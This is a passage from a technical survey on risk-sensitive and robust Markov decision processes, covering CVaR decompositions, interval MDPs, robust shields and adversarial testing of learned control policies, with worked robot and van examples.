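Chow and colleagues used the same calculation to search for a policy by choosing the best action for every pair of a state and a share. Many later algorithms built on this, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. But *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the search can return a wrong answer, however finely it divides the risk levels.

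Their counterexample, with payoffs turned into costs, could describe a delivery van that starts at a north or a south depot, each with probability 0.5. From the south, the delivery always costs 90. From the north, the van can take a road that costs 100, or a bridge that costs nothing with probability 0.6 and 150 with probability 0.4. The level is 0.5, so the conditional value-at-risk is the average cost over the worst half of the runs.

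If the van always takes the road, the worst half consists of all the runs from the north, and the CVaR is 100. If it always takes the bridge, the worst half consists of the runs that cost 150, which have probability 0.2, and runs from the south that cost 90, which make up the remaining 0.3. The CVaR is then (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90) / 0.5 = 114. The road is better, and the lowest achievable CVaR is 100.

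The reweighting formula finds the same two values by trying different compositions of the worst half:

| Part of the worst half that starts in the north | Bridge | Road | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 114 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

The CVaR of each policy is the highest value in its column, 114 for the bridge and 100 for the road. The shortcut takes the lower value in each row, then the highest of these, which gives 96, but no policy has a CVaR of 96. The shortcut in effect lets the van choose its route after the weights are fixed, although in reality the van has to choose first, and its route determines which outcomes make up the worst half.

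The budget method is not affected, because both of its steps are minimisations and can be done in either order. Hau and colleagues prove that tracking a risk level also works for VaR, for the same reason. For CVaR, tracking a risk level still evaluates a policy correctly if the policy's actions do not depend on the tracked level.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure by looking at how the method evaluates a single policy. In the van example, the shortcut's policy takes the road if the share at the north depot is at most 0.6 and the bridge if it is higher. The method gives this policy a value of 96, with a share of 0.6 at the north depot. A van that follows it therefore always takes the road, and its actual CVaR is 100. To get 100, the method would have to assign a share of 1 to the north depot, since all runs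 from there belong to the worst half. But at a share of 1 the policy takes the bridge, so the method would evaluate a route the van doesn't take.

Godbout and Durand prove that this holds in general. The method evaluates a policy correctly if and only if it can assign all histories shares that match the true worst runs, add up correctly from step to step, and lead the policy to the actions it actually takes. Otherwise, the method makes the policy look safer than it is.

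Godbout and Durand also show that a single policy based on the state and the share cannot always be optimal for every starting level. The van example shows this too. At level 0.7, the road is best, and the worst 30 percent of runs all come from the north, so the share there is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At level 0.2, the bridge is best, with a CVaR of 93.75 against 96.25 for the road. The worst 80 percent of runs then includes all the runs from the south, and the remaining 30 percent of all runs come from the north, so the share at the north depot is again 0.6. A single policy would have to take both the road and the bridge at the same share. Godbout and Durand's own example adds a third action, and each of three levels requires a different action at the same share. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Using budgets avoids the conflict in the van example, because level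 0.7 starts with a budget of 100 and level 0.2 with a budget of 0.

### Which measures need a larger state

The minimisation formula works only because the tool adds the budget to the state. Marthe and colleagues asked which measures don't need this. They considered MDPs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and algorithms that work backwards and keep the best action in each original state. They proved that among continuous measures, meaning those that change little when the distribution changes little, only the expected value and entropic risk can always be optimised this way. (Measures that rank all distributions in the same order count as the same.)

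The proof relies on two conditions. The first is that adding a fixed cost to two options must not reverse the preference between them, because an algorithm that works backwards has to compare the options without access to the cost already incurred. The probability that the total cost exceeds 36 violates this condition. For a stuck robot that has incurred a cost of 14, a tow is safer than a retry, but at a cost of 24, a retry is safer.

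The second condition is that mixing two options with the same third outcome must not reverse the preference either. CVaR violates this condition. If the robot is stuck and only the remaining cost counts, retrying until it docks has a CVaR of 52.5 at level 0.9 and a tow has 22, so the tow is better. At *start*, the same choice affects only a tenth of the runs, and the other nine tenths dock at a cost of 4. From there, retrying has a CVaR of 24 and the tow has 26, so retrying is better. With the detour closed, an algorithm that keeps the action with the lowest CVaR at *stuck* would therefore return policy C, although A has the lower CVaR from *start*. VaR also violates the second condition, although the theorem doesn't cover it directly because VaR is not continuous.

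Storing the exact distribution for every state doesn't extend the theorem's list of measures, because Marthe and colleagues' proof already allows for it. The difficulty is that the algorithm discards an action before it can determine which runs will be the worst.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add the total so far to the state. They call this total the stock and let the user choose its starting value, which corresponds to b. Distributional value iteration on the larger model can then optimise CVaR and the expected value of a function of the total cost, among other objectives. One application keeps several quantities close to target values. Storing distributions has an advantage here because ordinary value iteration cannot optimise some of these objectives, even with the stock.

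They also built a learning agent on this principle and tested it on grid worlds and the video game Pong. In Pong, they used the starting stock to specify a score, and a single trained agent could reach various scores within a range.

### Measuring risk at every step

Another approach changes the risk measure so that ordinary methods work again. Nested CVaR applies CVaR at every step, rather than once to the total cost of the run. The risk of a state is then the cost of the next action plus the CVaR of the next state's risk. Meggendorfer describes this kind of risk as accumulating along the run and traces it to 2010 work by Ruszczyński.

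At level 0.9, the worst tenth of a retry's outcomes are all failures, so the nested risk x of retrying forever satisfies x = 10 + x, which has no finite solution. The worst tenth of the outcomes of *short* are also all failures, so B's nested risk is 4 + 10 + 22 = 36.

| Policy | CVaR of the whole run, level 0.9 | Nested CVaR, level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | infinite |
| B | 25 | 36 |
| C | 26 | 26 |
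| D | 7 | 7 |

The two measures rank A, B and C in opposite orders. In the reweighting formula, CVaR of the whole run can make unlucky runs up to ten times as likely in total, whereas nested CVaR can make unlucky outcomes up to ten times as likely at every step. Nested CVaR therefore treats repeated failures as almost certain when each failure is quite likely by itself.

With nested CVaR, a solver needs only one number per state, and the best policy is memoryless. That policy also remains the best one if someone recalculates partway through a run. Minimising the CVaR of the whole run does not guarantee this. For example, with the detour closed, an operator who minimises whole-run CVaR at level 0.9 chooses policy A. If the robot gets stuck and the operator recalculates at the same level for the remaining cost, a tow looks much better than retrying.

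A drawback of nested CVaR is that the cost distribution alone does not determine it. If a single random draw at the start decided how many retries the robot needed, policy A would have the same cost distribution as before, but its nested CVaR would be 24 instead of infinite. If a designer sets a limit on nested CVaR, whether a policy meets it therefore depends on how the model divides a run into steps.

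A limit on nested CVaR also doesn't guarantee the same limit on the CVaR of the whole run, although nested CVaR is at least as high as whole-run CVaR for all four policies in the table. Suppose a lift takes a robot to one of two floors with equal probability. On the first floor, its task always costs 20. On the second, it costs 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. At level 0.5, each floor has a CVaR of 20, so the nested CVaR is 20 too. But the worst half of all runs contains the runs that cost 100, which have probability 0.05, and runs that cost 20, with a total probability of 0.45. The CVaR of the whole run is therefore (0.05 × 100 + 0.45 × 20) / 0.5 = 28.

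Nested CVaR can also be far too strict for the docking robot's requirement. The policy that follows B with probability 0.2 and A otherwise meets that requirement, but its nested CVaR is infinite.

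## Allowing for errors in the transition probabilities

Nested CVaR in effect raises the probability of unlucky transitions. Analysts also vary transition probabilities because they rarely know them exactly, and a guarantee should still hold under the likely errors.

Small errors in the transition probabilities can greatly change the hazard probability. At each step, the slow machine from the section on solvers has a 0.0001 probability of failing dangerously and the same probability of shutting down safely, so its hazard probability is 0.5. If the two probabilities are really 0.00011 and 0.00009, the hazard probability is 0.55. The certificate for "at most 0.501" was valid for the original model, but a checker would reject it for the new one because one step with the new probabilities raises 0.501 to 0.50101.

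Optimising a policy makes its guarantee more sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. The lowest-cost policy that meets the docking robot's requirement follows B with probability 0.2 and A otherwise, and it exceeds the budget with probability exactly 0.01, the maximum allowed. If *short* gets the robot stuck even slightly more often than the model assumes, that policy violates the requirement.

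### Intervals in place of exact probabilities

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. Its uncertainty set contains every choice of transition probabilities that lies within these bounds and adds up to 1 for each action. A policy meets a requirement robustly if it meets it for every choice in the set.

Suppose the docking robot gets stuck with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, and a retry succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. PRISM accepts such bounds directly. In the notation shown in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the action *short* could read

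`[short] s=0 -> [0.88,0.92]:(s'=2) + [0.08,0.12]:(s'=1);`

where 0, 1 and 2 stand for *start*, *stuck* and *docked*.

Volk and colleagues allowed for errors in the transition probabilities of First Orchard by letting each face of the die have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. With a fair die, the highest achievable probability of winning is 0.6314. It falls to 0.4315 with the worst probabilities in that range and rises to 0.7961 with the best. They found that these changes to the die affect the result much more than the players' strategy does.

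### The robust Bellman step

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the calculation as a game against an imagined opponent, called nature. The policy chooses an action, and the opponent then chooses the worst probabilities the uncertainty set allows. For expected cost, the equation for each state becomes

x(s) = min_a { c(s, a) + max_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) · x(s′) }

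where U(s, a) is the set of allowed probabilities for action a in state s. Robust value iteration applies this equation repeatedly, as ordinary value iteration does.

The equation assumes that the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently of the others. This property is called (s,a)-rectangularity, and interval MDPs have it by definition. In a weaker version, s-rectangularity, the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on a shared unknown quantity, but those for different states may not.

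For intervals, the opponent's maximisation needs only a sort. The solver gives every successor its lower bound and then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the worst successor and filling each one up to its upper bound. Suppose *short* could also leave the robot at a side door, from which it still needs 5 to dock:

| Successor | Remaining cost | Interval | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
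| *stuck* | 22 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.12 |
| side door | 5 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.08 |
| *docked* | 0 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.92, which leaves 0.08 to assign. The solver gives 0.04 to *stuck*, which brings it to its upper bound, and the other 0.04 to the side door. The worst expected remaining cost is therefore 0.12 × 22 + 0.08 × 5 = 3.04. To find the best case, the solver sorts the successors in the opposite order.

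In the original docking problem, the equation at *stuck* is x = min(10 + 0.6x, 22). Iterating from 0 gives 10, 16, 19.6, 21.76 and then 22, where the tow costs less than another retry. At *start*, the value is 4 + 0.12 × 22 = 6.64, which policy C achieves.

Most of these methods require that errors can't change which transitions are possible, so a lower bound of 0 is allowed only if the upper bound is 0 too. If a retry could have a success probability of 0, policy A might retry forever and its worst expected cost would be infinite. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers models with intervals that have a lower bound of 0 and a positive upper bound, which it calls unstable. Checking temporal logic requirements on these models is more like solving a game and needs a special kind of automaton.

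### The docking robot in the worst case

All four policies have the same worst case, in which the robot gets stuck with probability 0.12 and a retry succeeds with probability 0.4. Each cell shows the value with the original probabilities and then the worst value.

| Policy | P(X > 36) | Expected cost | CVaR, 0.9 | CVaR, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0125 → 0.0259 | 6.0 → 7.0 | 24 → 32 | 56.5 → 77.3 |
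| B | 0 → 0 | 6.1 → 6.784 | 25 → 29.8 | 36 → 36 |
| C | 0 → 0 | 6.2 → 6.64 | 26 → 26 | 26 → 26 |
| D | 0 → 0 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 |

A goes from the lowest expected cost to a tie for the highest. Its probability of overspending is 0.12 × 0.6³ = 0.0259 in the worst case and 0.08 × 0.4³ = 0.0051 in the best, so A meets the requirement under only some of the allowed probabilities, and a robust guarantee has to hold under all of them.

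B never exceeds the budget, because its three routes cost 4, 14 and 36 however likely each of them is. This guarantee depends only on which transitions are possible. It assumes that the tow always works, and an analyst who doubts this would also need an interval for the probability that it does.

A worst-case criterion doesn't distinguish between A and D, which both have a worst expected cost of 7. But A's expected cost is 7 only if both probabilities are at their worst values. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) breaks such ties by rejecting a policy if another is at least as good for every choice of probabilities in the uncertainty set and strictly better for some. This rules out D if policies are compared by expected cost alone. The paper's algorithm finds a policy that is optimal in the worst case and passes this second test,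 with little more computation than robust value iteration.

### What the independence assumption costs

The worst case in the table combines the highest probability of getting stuck with the lowest probability that a retry succeeds, but the two may be linked. Suppose they are uncertain because we don't know how wet the floor is, and the robot gets stuck more often on a wet floor but also frees itself more easily. On a dry floor, it gets stuck with probability 0.08 and a retry succeeds with probability 0.4. On a wet floor, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.6. On a damp floor, both are the same fraction of the way between these values.

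Policy A's expected cost is then 6.0 on every floor, because 0.08/0.4 and 0.12/0.6 are both 0.2. The worst-case expected costs of B and C are 6.26 and 6.64, so A again has the lowest worst-case expected cost of the four policies. Treating the two intervals as independent had raised A's worst-case expected cost to 7.0 and made C look best. A's worst-case probability of overspending falls from 0.0259 to 0.0173, which still violates the requirement.

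The die in First Orchard has the same problem. The intervals allow a differently biased die in every position of the game, so the opponent can always lower the probability of the fruit that the players still need. A single die with a fixed bias couldn't do that, so 0.4315 is probably too pessimistic for a faulty die. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind, where the wind doesn't depend on how the drone flies.

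The reward a policy can secure also depends on whether the opponent knows the action. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, one unknown number between 0.1 and 0.9 affects two actions in opposite ways. The policy can secure a reward of 75 if the opponent has to fix the number before the policy acts, but only 55 if the opponent chooses it after seeing the action.

Dropping independence makes the calculation much harder. Even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, and the best policy may need both memory and randomisation. With convex sets, the problem can be solved in polynomial time under either form of rectangularity. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that these two forms are the only ones for which a state-by-state equation works in general. Exceptions exist under extra assumptions, such as when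 all the transition probabilities are fixed mixtures of a few unknown distributions. Grand-Clément (2026) collects several such classes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

Two recent methods address the harder problem. The first, from *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025), works with a finite set of possible environments, one of which applies for the whole run. It looks for a single policy that is good enough in all of them and has a prescribed form, such as a small decision tree. A logic solver fixes part of the policy, and Storm calculates the best value that any completion of it could reach. If that value is too low, the method discards all the completions at once. In tests on a few hundred benchmarks, it was orders of magnitude faster than putting the whole problem into one optimisation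 program. It can also prove that no decision tree of a given size is good enough.

Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, consider Markov chains whose probabilities come from a machine-learning predictor. A hospital might use a patient's age and test results to predict the chances of recovery and relapse, and want to know the highest expected cost of treatment for patients over 60. The same inputs determine all the probabilities, as the floor does for the robot, so they can't all take their worst values independently. Maaz and Chan turn the question into an optimisation problem that contains products of two unknowns, a probability and the value of the next state. Their method first bounds the predictor's outputs, then uses these bounds to bound the values of the states. This made it up to 100 times as fast as existing solvers, which also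 look for the exact optimum. The guarantee applies to the predicted probabilities, so if the predictor is wrong about patients over 60, the highest cost can be wrong too.

### Intervals from data

If nobody knows the probabilities, the intervals have to come from observations. Suppose the robot has tried *short* n times and got stuck k times. Hoeffding's inequality says that the true probability lies within ε of k/n with confidence 1 − δ if

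n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.02 and 95 percent confidence, the formula requires 4,612 attempts. This is cautious because the formula holds for every possible probability. An exact interval for a proportion near 0.1 needs only about a thousand attempts. The retry probability has a wider interval, with ε = 0.1, so 185 retries are enough.

Each of these intervals has a 5 percent chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one misses it can be almost 10 percent. For a joint confidence of 95 percent with m intervals, each should have an error probability of δ/m. With two intervals, the required numbers rise to 5,478 attempts at *short* and 220 retries. A robot that follows policy A makes 0.2 retries per docking on average, so after 5,478 dockings it has about five times as many retries as it needs.

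The correction for joint confidence grows slowly with the number of transitions. The sepsis model has 112,821 transitions, and giving each one an interval of ±0.02 at a joint confidence of 95 percent would take about 19,200 observations of each action in each state, roughly four times the number needed for a single interval. The main difficulty is that every action in each of the 717 states needs its own sample of this size, and the records cover only about 17,000 patients.

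The 95 percent confidence level is also separate from the 0.01 in the robot's requirement. A robust result for learned intervals gives 95 percent confidence, based on the data, that the probability of overspending stays below 0.01. If an interval misses the true value, the result does not guarantee that bound.

In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) use the structure of the system to reduce the amount of data needed. One of their examples is a network in which each machine's chance of failing depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states. Ten machines have 1,024 joint states and over a million possible transitions per action, but if each machine has two neighbours, 80 failure probabilities describe the whole network. They found experimentally that learning the parts separately can reduce the number of samples needed by orders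 of magnitude.

Putting the parts back together can add pessimism. Suppose one component fails with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and another, independently, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the bounds, as PRISM does, gives an interval for each of the four joint outcomes:

| Outcome | Interval | One allowed choice |
|---|---|---|
| both fail | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.18 |
| only the first fails | 0.14 to 0.54 | 0.14 |
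| only the second fails | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.24 |
| neither fails | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.44 |

In the last column, the second component fails with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, although its interval ends at 0.3. Schnitzer and colleagues add linear constraints that relate the probabilities of the four outcomes to those of the components. These constraints rule out this choice and bring the second component's highest failure probability back to 0.3. In general, they still allow some impossible combinations, so the result may be too pessimistic but never too optimistic.

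### Robust shields

Wider probability intervals leave a controller less freedom to choose its actions. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) looks for the largest set of actions that can be left open while every resulting policy meets the requirement for all transition probabilities within the intervals. In its example, a robot can reach its goal with one fast move or two safer, slower ones, and must succeed with probability at least 0.65. Both options are allowed if the probabilities may be off by at most 0.05, but only the fast move is allowed if they may be off by 0.1, because the slower route involves two uncertain moves and so is more affected by errors. The method works on models with hundreds of thousands of states.

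The shields described earlier assumed exact probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield for uncertain probabilities in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The shield tracks how much probability of failure is still allowed. Before each step, the agent proposes an action and an allowance for each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if the average allowance after the step, under the worst-case probabilities, is no higher than the current allowance. No state may get an allowance below its unavoidable risk of failure.

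The docking robot starts with an allowance of 0.01. If it assigns nothing to *docked*, it can assign up to 0.01/0.12 = 0.083 to *stuck*. After a failed retry, which has probability up to 0.6, the allowance can be 0.083/0.6 = 0.139. The robot's accumulated cost is now 14, and another retry carries a risk of at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The shield therefore lets it retry with probability at most 0.139/0.36 = 0.39, compared with 0.8 when the probabilities were exact.

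Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits exactly the safe policies. This is compatible with the theorem that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive, because their shield uses information from the agent that the earlier shields didn't have. In the building with two wings, the agent now has to assign its allowance of 0.5 before it enters a wing. If it assigns 1 to the east and 0 to the west, the shield can permit the eastern shortcut and block the western one.

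If the shield uses probability intervals learned from data, its guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals. Only the transitions that matter for safety need to be learned. In the experiments, these shields kept agents safe in environments with unknown probabilities, and the agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew. Shields built on single estimates instead of intervals could violate the safety limit.

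### Quantiles, distributions and CVaR

PRISM and Storm run robust value iteration for probabilities of reaching a state and for expected costs. A budget requirement can also be expressed as a probability of reaching a state if the state includes the cost so far. But this lets the opponent choose different transition probabilities for *stuck* at a cost of 4 and *stuck* at a cost of 14, because the solver treats them as separate states.

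Suilen and colleagues explain that, under (s,a)-rectangularity, an opponent who may change the probabilities at every visit can do no more harm than one who has to keep them fixed. This holds for expected costs and for hazards without a budget, but not for hazards with one. Suppose a stuck robot has 30 left in its budget and always retries. Each retry costs 10 and docks the robot with probability 0.5. Otherwise the retry either fails or ends in a jam, which costs a further 15 before the robot docks. The probability of a jam is unknown but lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

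With 30 left, a jam is harmless because the total is only 25, so the opponent makes a failure as likely as possible, 0.4. With 20 left, a jam always exceeds the budget, while after a failure the robot still has a 0.5 chance of docking in time. The opponent therefore makes a jam as likely as possible, which gives a risk of 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. The solver returns 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, but with any fixed probability of a jam, the risk is at most 0.12. If the limit were 0.15, the solver would fail to confirm a requirement that the robot meets.

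Repeating the calculation for increasing budgets gives the worst-case quantile. For policy A, the 0.99 quantile rises from 44 to 54. The results for all budgets form an upper bound on the probability of exceeding each budget. This curve need not be the cost distribution of any allowed model, because the worst model can depend on the budget. In the jam example with fixed probabilities, a jam probability of 0.1 is worst for a budget of 30, and 0.4 is worst for a budget of 20.

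The budget method for CVaR also works here, with robust value iteration minimising the worst-case expected excess over b for each b. It gives an upper bound on the policy's true worst-case CVaR. The bound may be too high because the opponent can choose different transition probabilities for each b. For policy A at level 0.99, b = 54 gives exactly 77.3.

The techniques needed to compute robust quantiles and CVaR therefore exist, but the published methods mostly do not combine them. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues assume exact probabilities in their distributional queries. Suilen and colleagues list objectives for robust MDPs beyond expected reward, including temporal logic and long-run averages but not quantiles or CVaR.

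In reinforcement learning, Ni and Lai (2024) go further. Their paper, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, shows how to optimise CVaR for the worst model in an uncertainty set. Existing risk-sensitive methods apply when the set is fixed in advance. For sets that depend on the state and action, they define a new risk measure and show that optimising it is equivalent to solving the robust problem. An implementation that relies on the risk-level shortcut from the last section would inherit the shortcut's errors, however small the uncertainty set.

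Some papers apply CVaR to uncertainty about which model is right, rather than to the variation in cost between runs. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, uses only each model's expected return. Suppose the probability of getting stuck is either 0.08 or 0.12, and engineers consider both equally likely. Policy C's expected cost is then 5.76 or 6.64, and its CVaR over models at level 0.5 is 6.64. Its CVaR over runs at the same level is 8.4, because the costliest half of the runs includes every run that ends with a tow. A limit on CVaR over models protects against a wrong model, but it doesn't limit the cost of the worst runs.

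## Testing learned policies against disturbed observations and continuous inputs

A policy can fail even when every transition probability in the model is right, because it acts on a reading of the state that may be wrong. Policy B takes *short*, retries once if it gets stuck, and calls a tow if the retry fails, so it relies on a counter of failed retries. If the counter sometimes reads zero after a failed retry, the robot will retry again instead of calling a tow, and its cost can exceed 36.

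If these errors are random and their rate is known, an analyst can add them to the model as another source of randomness. If nobody knows when they occur, or if an attacker causes them, the analysis has to cover the worst possible pattern of errors.

### Random errors with a known rate

Let O(o | s) be the probability that the policy receives the reading o when the true state is s. For a policy π that picks one action per reading, the induced chain is

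P_π(s, s′) = Σ_o O(o | s) · P(s, π(o), s′)

The chain's states are still the true states and, as with randomised policies, a cost distribution takes a separate state for each action.

Suppose each reading after a failure is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others. B's first retry fails with probability 0.05, which leaves the robot stuck at a cost of 14. From there, the run can continue in these ways:

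| What happens next | Probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| correct reading, tow | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 36 |
| wrong reading, second retry docks | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 24 |
| wrong reading, second retry fails, correct reading, tow | 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 | 46 |
| two wrong readings, third retry docks | 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 34 |
| two wrong readings, third retry fails | 0.0005 | at least 44 |

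The cost exceeds 36 in the third and fifth rows, whose probabilities total 0.0045. The designers allow 0.01, so B still meets the requirement.

The expected cost falls from 6.1 to 6.09 because another retry costs less on average than a tow. Someone who tested the robot only on its average cost would conclude the faulty counter was an improvement, but the CVaR at level 0.99 rises from 36 to 41.

For an error rate e, the probability of overspending is 0.025e(1 − e/2). This probability reaches 0.01 when e is about 0.55, so a rough estimate of e is enough here. At e = 1 the robot follows policy A, and the probability is 0.0125, as before.

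The result also depends on the assumption that readings are independent. If one robot in five has a counter that always reads zero, the rate is still 0.2, but the probability of overspending is 0.2 × 0.0125 = 0.0025. Even if readings are dependent, overspending requires a wrong reading after the first failure and then a second failed retry, so at this rate its probability is at most 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005.

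### Error rates for cameras

For a robot that sees through a camera, the error rates usually come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a vision network mistakes one state for another. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how to turn such a matrix into a Markov chain for the combined perception and control system. The chain gives the probability that the system satisfies a temporal logic formula. They also varied the network's precision and recall to see how this probability changed.

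Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to TaxiNet, a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. They ran the network on 11,108 test images and divided each count in the matrix by the total for its true state. This requires neither the network's weights nor a model of the camera. The estimates are least certain for states that appear in few of the images, which may well include those where the aircraft is far off the centre line. An analyst could replace the estimates with intervals, as in the last section.

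Another problem is that consecutive images look alike, so a network that misreads one because of glare will probably misread the next. A chain built from a single matrix instead draws each error independently. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate error distribution for each scenario. Its PRISM model stores the scenario in a variable and draws each state estimate from that scenario's distribution. This captures correlations that the scenario causes, but the model still treats errors within a scenario as independent.

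Noise can also arise inside the policy. In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross (2025) studied policies that run on quantum circuits, where each gate may introduce an error. His tool calculates how the noise changes the action probabilities, builds the induced chain and checks it with Storm. Bit-flip and depolarizing noise made the policies worse in all three test environments, but a small amount of amplitude damping, a gradual loss of energy, sometimes helped. In the Ski environment, the result with damping was 27 percent better than that of a conventional policy, though this difference reflects both the noise and the other differences between the two policies. The results are exact for simulated noise but only approximate for real hardware, because nobody knows its noise exactly.

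### An opponent who chooses the errors

For worst-case errors, the analyst lists the readings that are possible in each true state and lets an opponent pick one. The policy's response to each reading is fixed, so the opponent in effect chooses among the actions that these readings would trigger. The result is an MDP in which the choices belong to the opponent. Its highest hazard probability satisfies

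v(s) = max_o Σ_s′ P(s, π(o), s′) · v(s′)

where o ranges over the allowed readings in s. For a budget requirement, the state must also include the cost so far.

In the case of policy B, the opponent can make the counter read zero after any failure:

| Stuck at cost | Correct reading | Wrong reading | Opponent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | tow, overspends with probability 1 | retry, at best 0.5 | correct |
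| 14 | tow, overspends with probability 0 | retry, then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | wrong |

The opponent therefore falsifies the reading after the first failure and leaves the next one unchanged. The robot retries twice, then calls a tow and ends at 46. This outcome has probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the requirement fails, and the single false reading makes B the worst of all policies for this requirement.

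More errors would make overspending less likely. An opponent who falsified every reading would turn B into policy A, whose probability of overspending is only 0.0125, so a test with a permanently broken counter would understate the risk by half. The opponent's best plan also depends on the measure. Going from one false reading to three in a row raises the CVaR at level 0.99 from 46 to 57.75, but lowers the probability of overspending back to 0.0125. An opponent who wanted to raise the expected cost would never falsify anything, because each extra retry lowers that cost.

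This matters because much of the research on robust reinforcement learning measures expected reward. For example, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) considers an opponent who alters a robot's actions, after the policy has chosen them, to minimise the expected return. The paper notes that finding the worst alterations for a fixed policy amounts to solving another MDP, with the policy as part of the environment. Judged by expected cost, policy B would be perfectly robust to false zeros, since its worst expected cost is still 6.1.

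The 0.025 figure covers every pattern of sensor errors, including correlated ones, without requiring any error rates. It may seem too pessimistic for a robot that nobody is attacking, since sensor faults aren't chosen to cause failures. But if a policy passes this test, the analyst needs no further information about the sensor's errors. If it fails, the analyst can restrict the opponent. When the opponent has at most a 0.2 chance of falsifying each reading, its best result is 0.005, and B passes again.

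### Disturbing trained policies and checking them again

Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, tested trained networks against disturbed observations. Each state is a list of whole numbers, and at every step an opponent may change one input by at most a fixed amount. For each reachable state, the tool queries the network on all allowed versions of the input and keeps every action the network chooses. Storm then solves the resulting MDP for the worst case. They compared this method with a gradient attack, which uses the network's weights to find a change in the same input that disturbs the network's decision.

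| Task | Disturbed input | Largest change | Property | Increase, worst case | Increase, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | "done" | 1 | drives on forever with a passenger | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Taxi | fuel | 2 | runs out of fuel with a passenger | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Stock market | selling price | 1 | goes bankrupt | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Collision avoidance | obstacle's position | 1 | collides within 100 steps | 0.86 | 0.46 |
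| Smart grid | non-renewable energy | 1 | blackout within 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.39 |

The original probabilities for the taxi and the stock market were 0. For the last two tasks, the paper lists original probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 and worst cases of 0.87 and 0.97, which don't match the listed increases. Original probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 would match, so 0.1 and 0.2 are probably errors.

The gradient attack was much weaker because it works on one decision at a time and does not take the property into account. Testing the stock market policy with only that attack would have shown an increase of 0.08 instead of 0.81. The worst-case analysis took about a minute at most, but it needs more memory than a fixed attack, which gives a Markov chain, because it has to keep all the actions an opponent could trigger.

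Some of these disturbances are large. The taxi's tank holds 10 units, so a change of 2 is a fifth of the full range, and few policies could avoid running out of fuel when the reading is off by that much. The results therefore reflect which inputs the policy needs as much as they reflect its weaknesses.

Gross and colleagues also trained the taxi policy for another 5,000 episodes while attacking the "done" input. Attacking that input then had no effect, but attacks on each of the other inputs now had an impact of 1, which a test of the "done" input alone would not have revealed.

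In the sepsis study, Gross changed an input and verified again, and later work extended this idea. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (2023) comes closer to bounding a distribution. Its method searches for a function that assigns a number to each state, such that the reward of the next step plus the next state's expected number is never higher than the current state's number. The starting state's number is then an upper bound on the expected total reward under the disturbance, and a similar function gives a lower bound. For policy A's cost, the values 6 at *start* and 20 at *stuck* satisfy the condition.

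The paper also uses these functions to derive tail bounds, which are upper bounds on the probability that the total reward passes a given threshold. For a cost, this is the probability that a budget requirement restricts. Evaluating the bound at many thresholds would give an upper bound on the whole tail, but not the distribution itself.

### Checking a single decision

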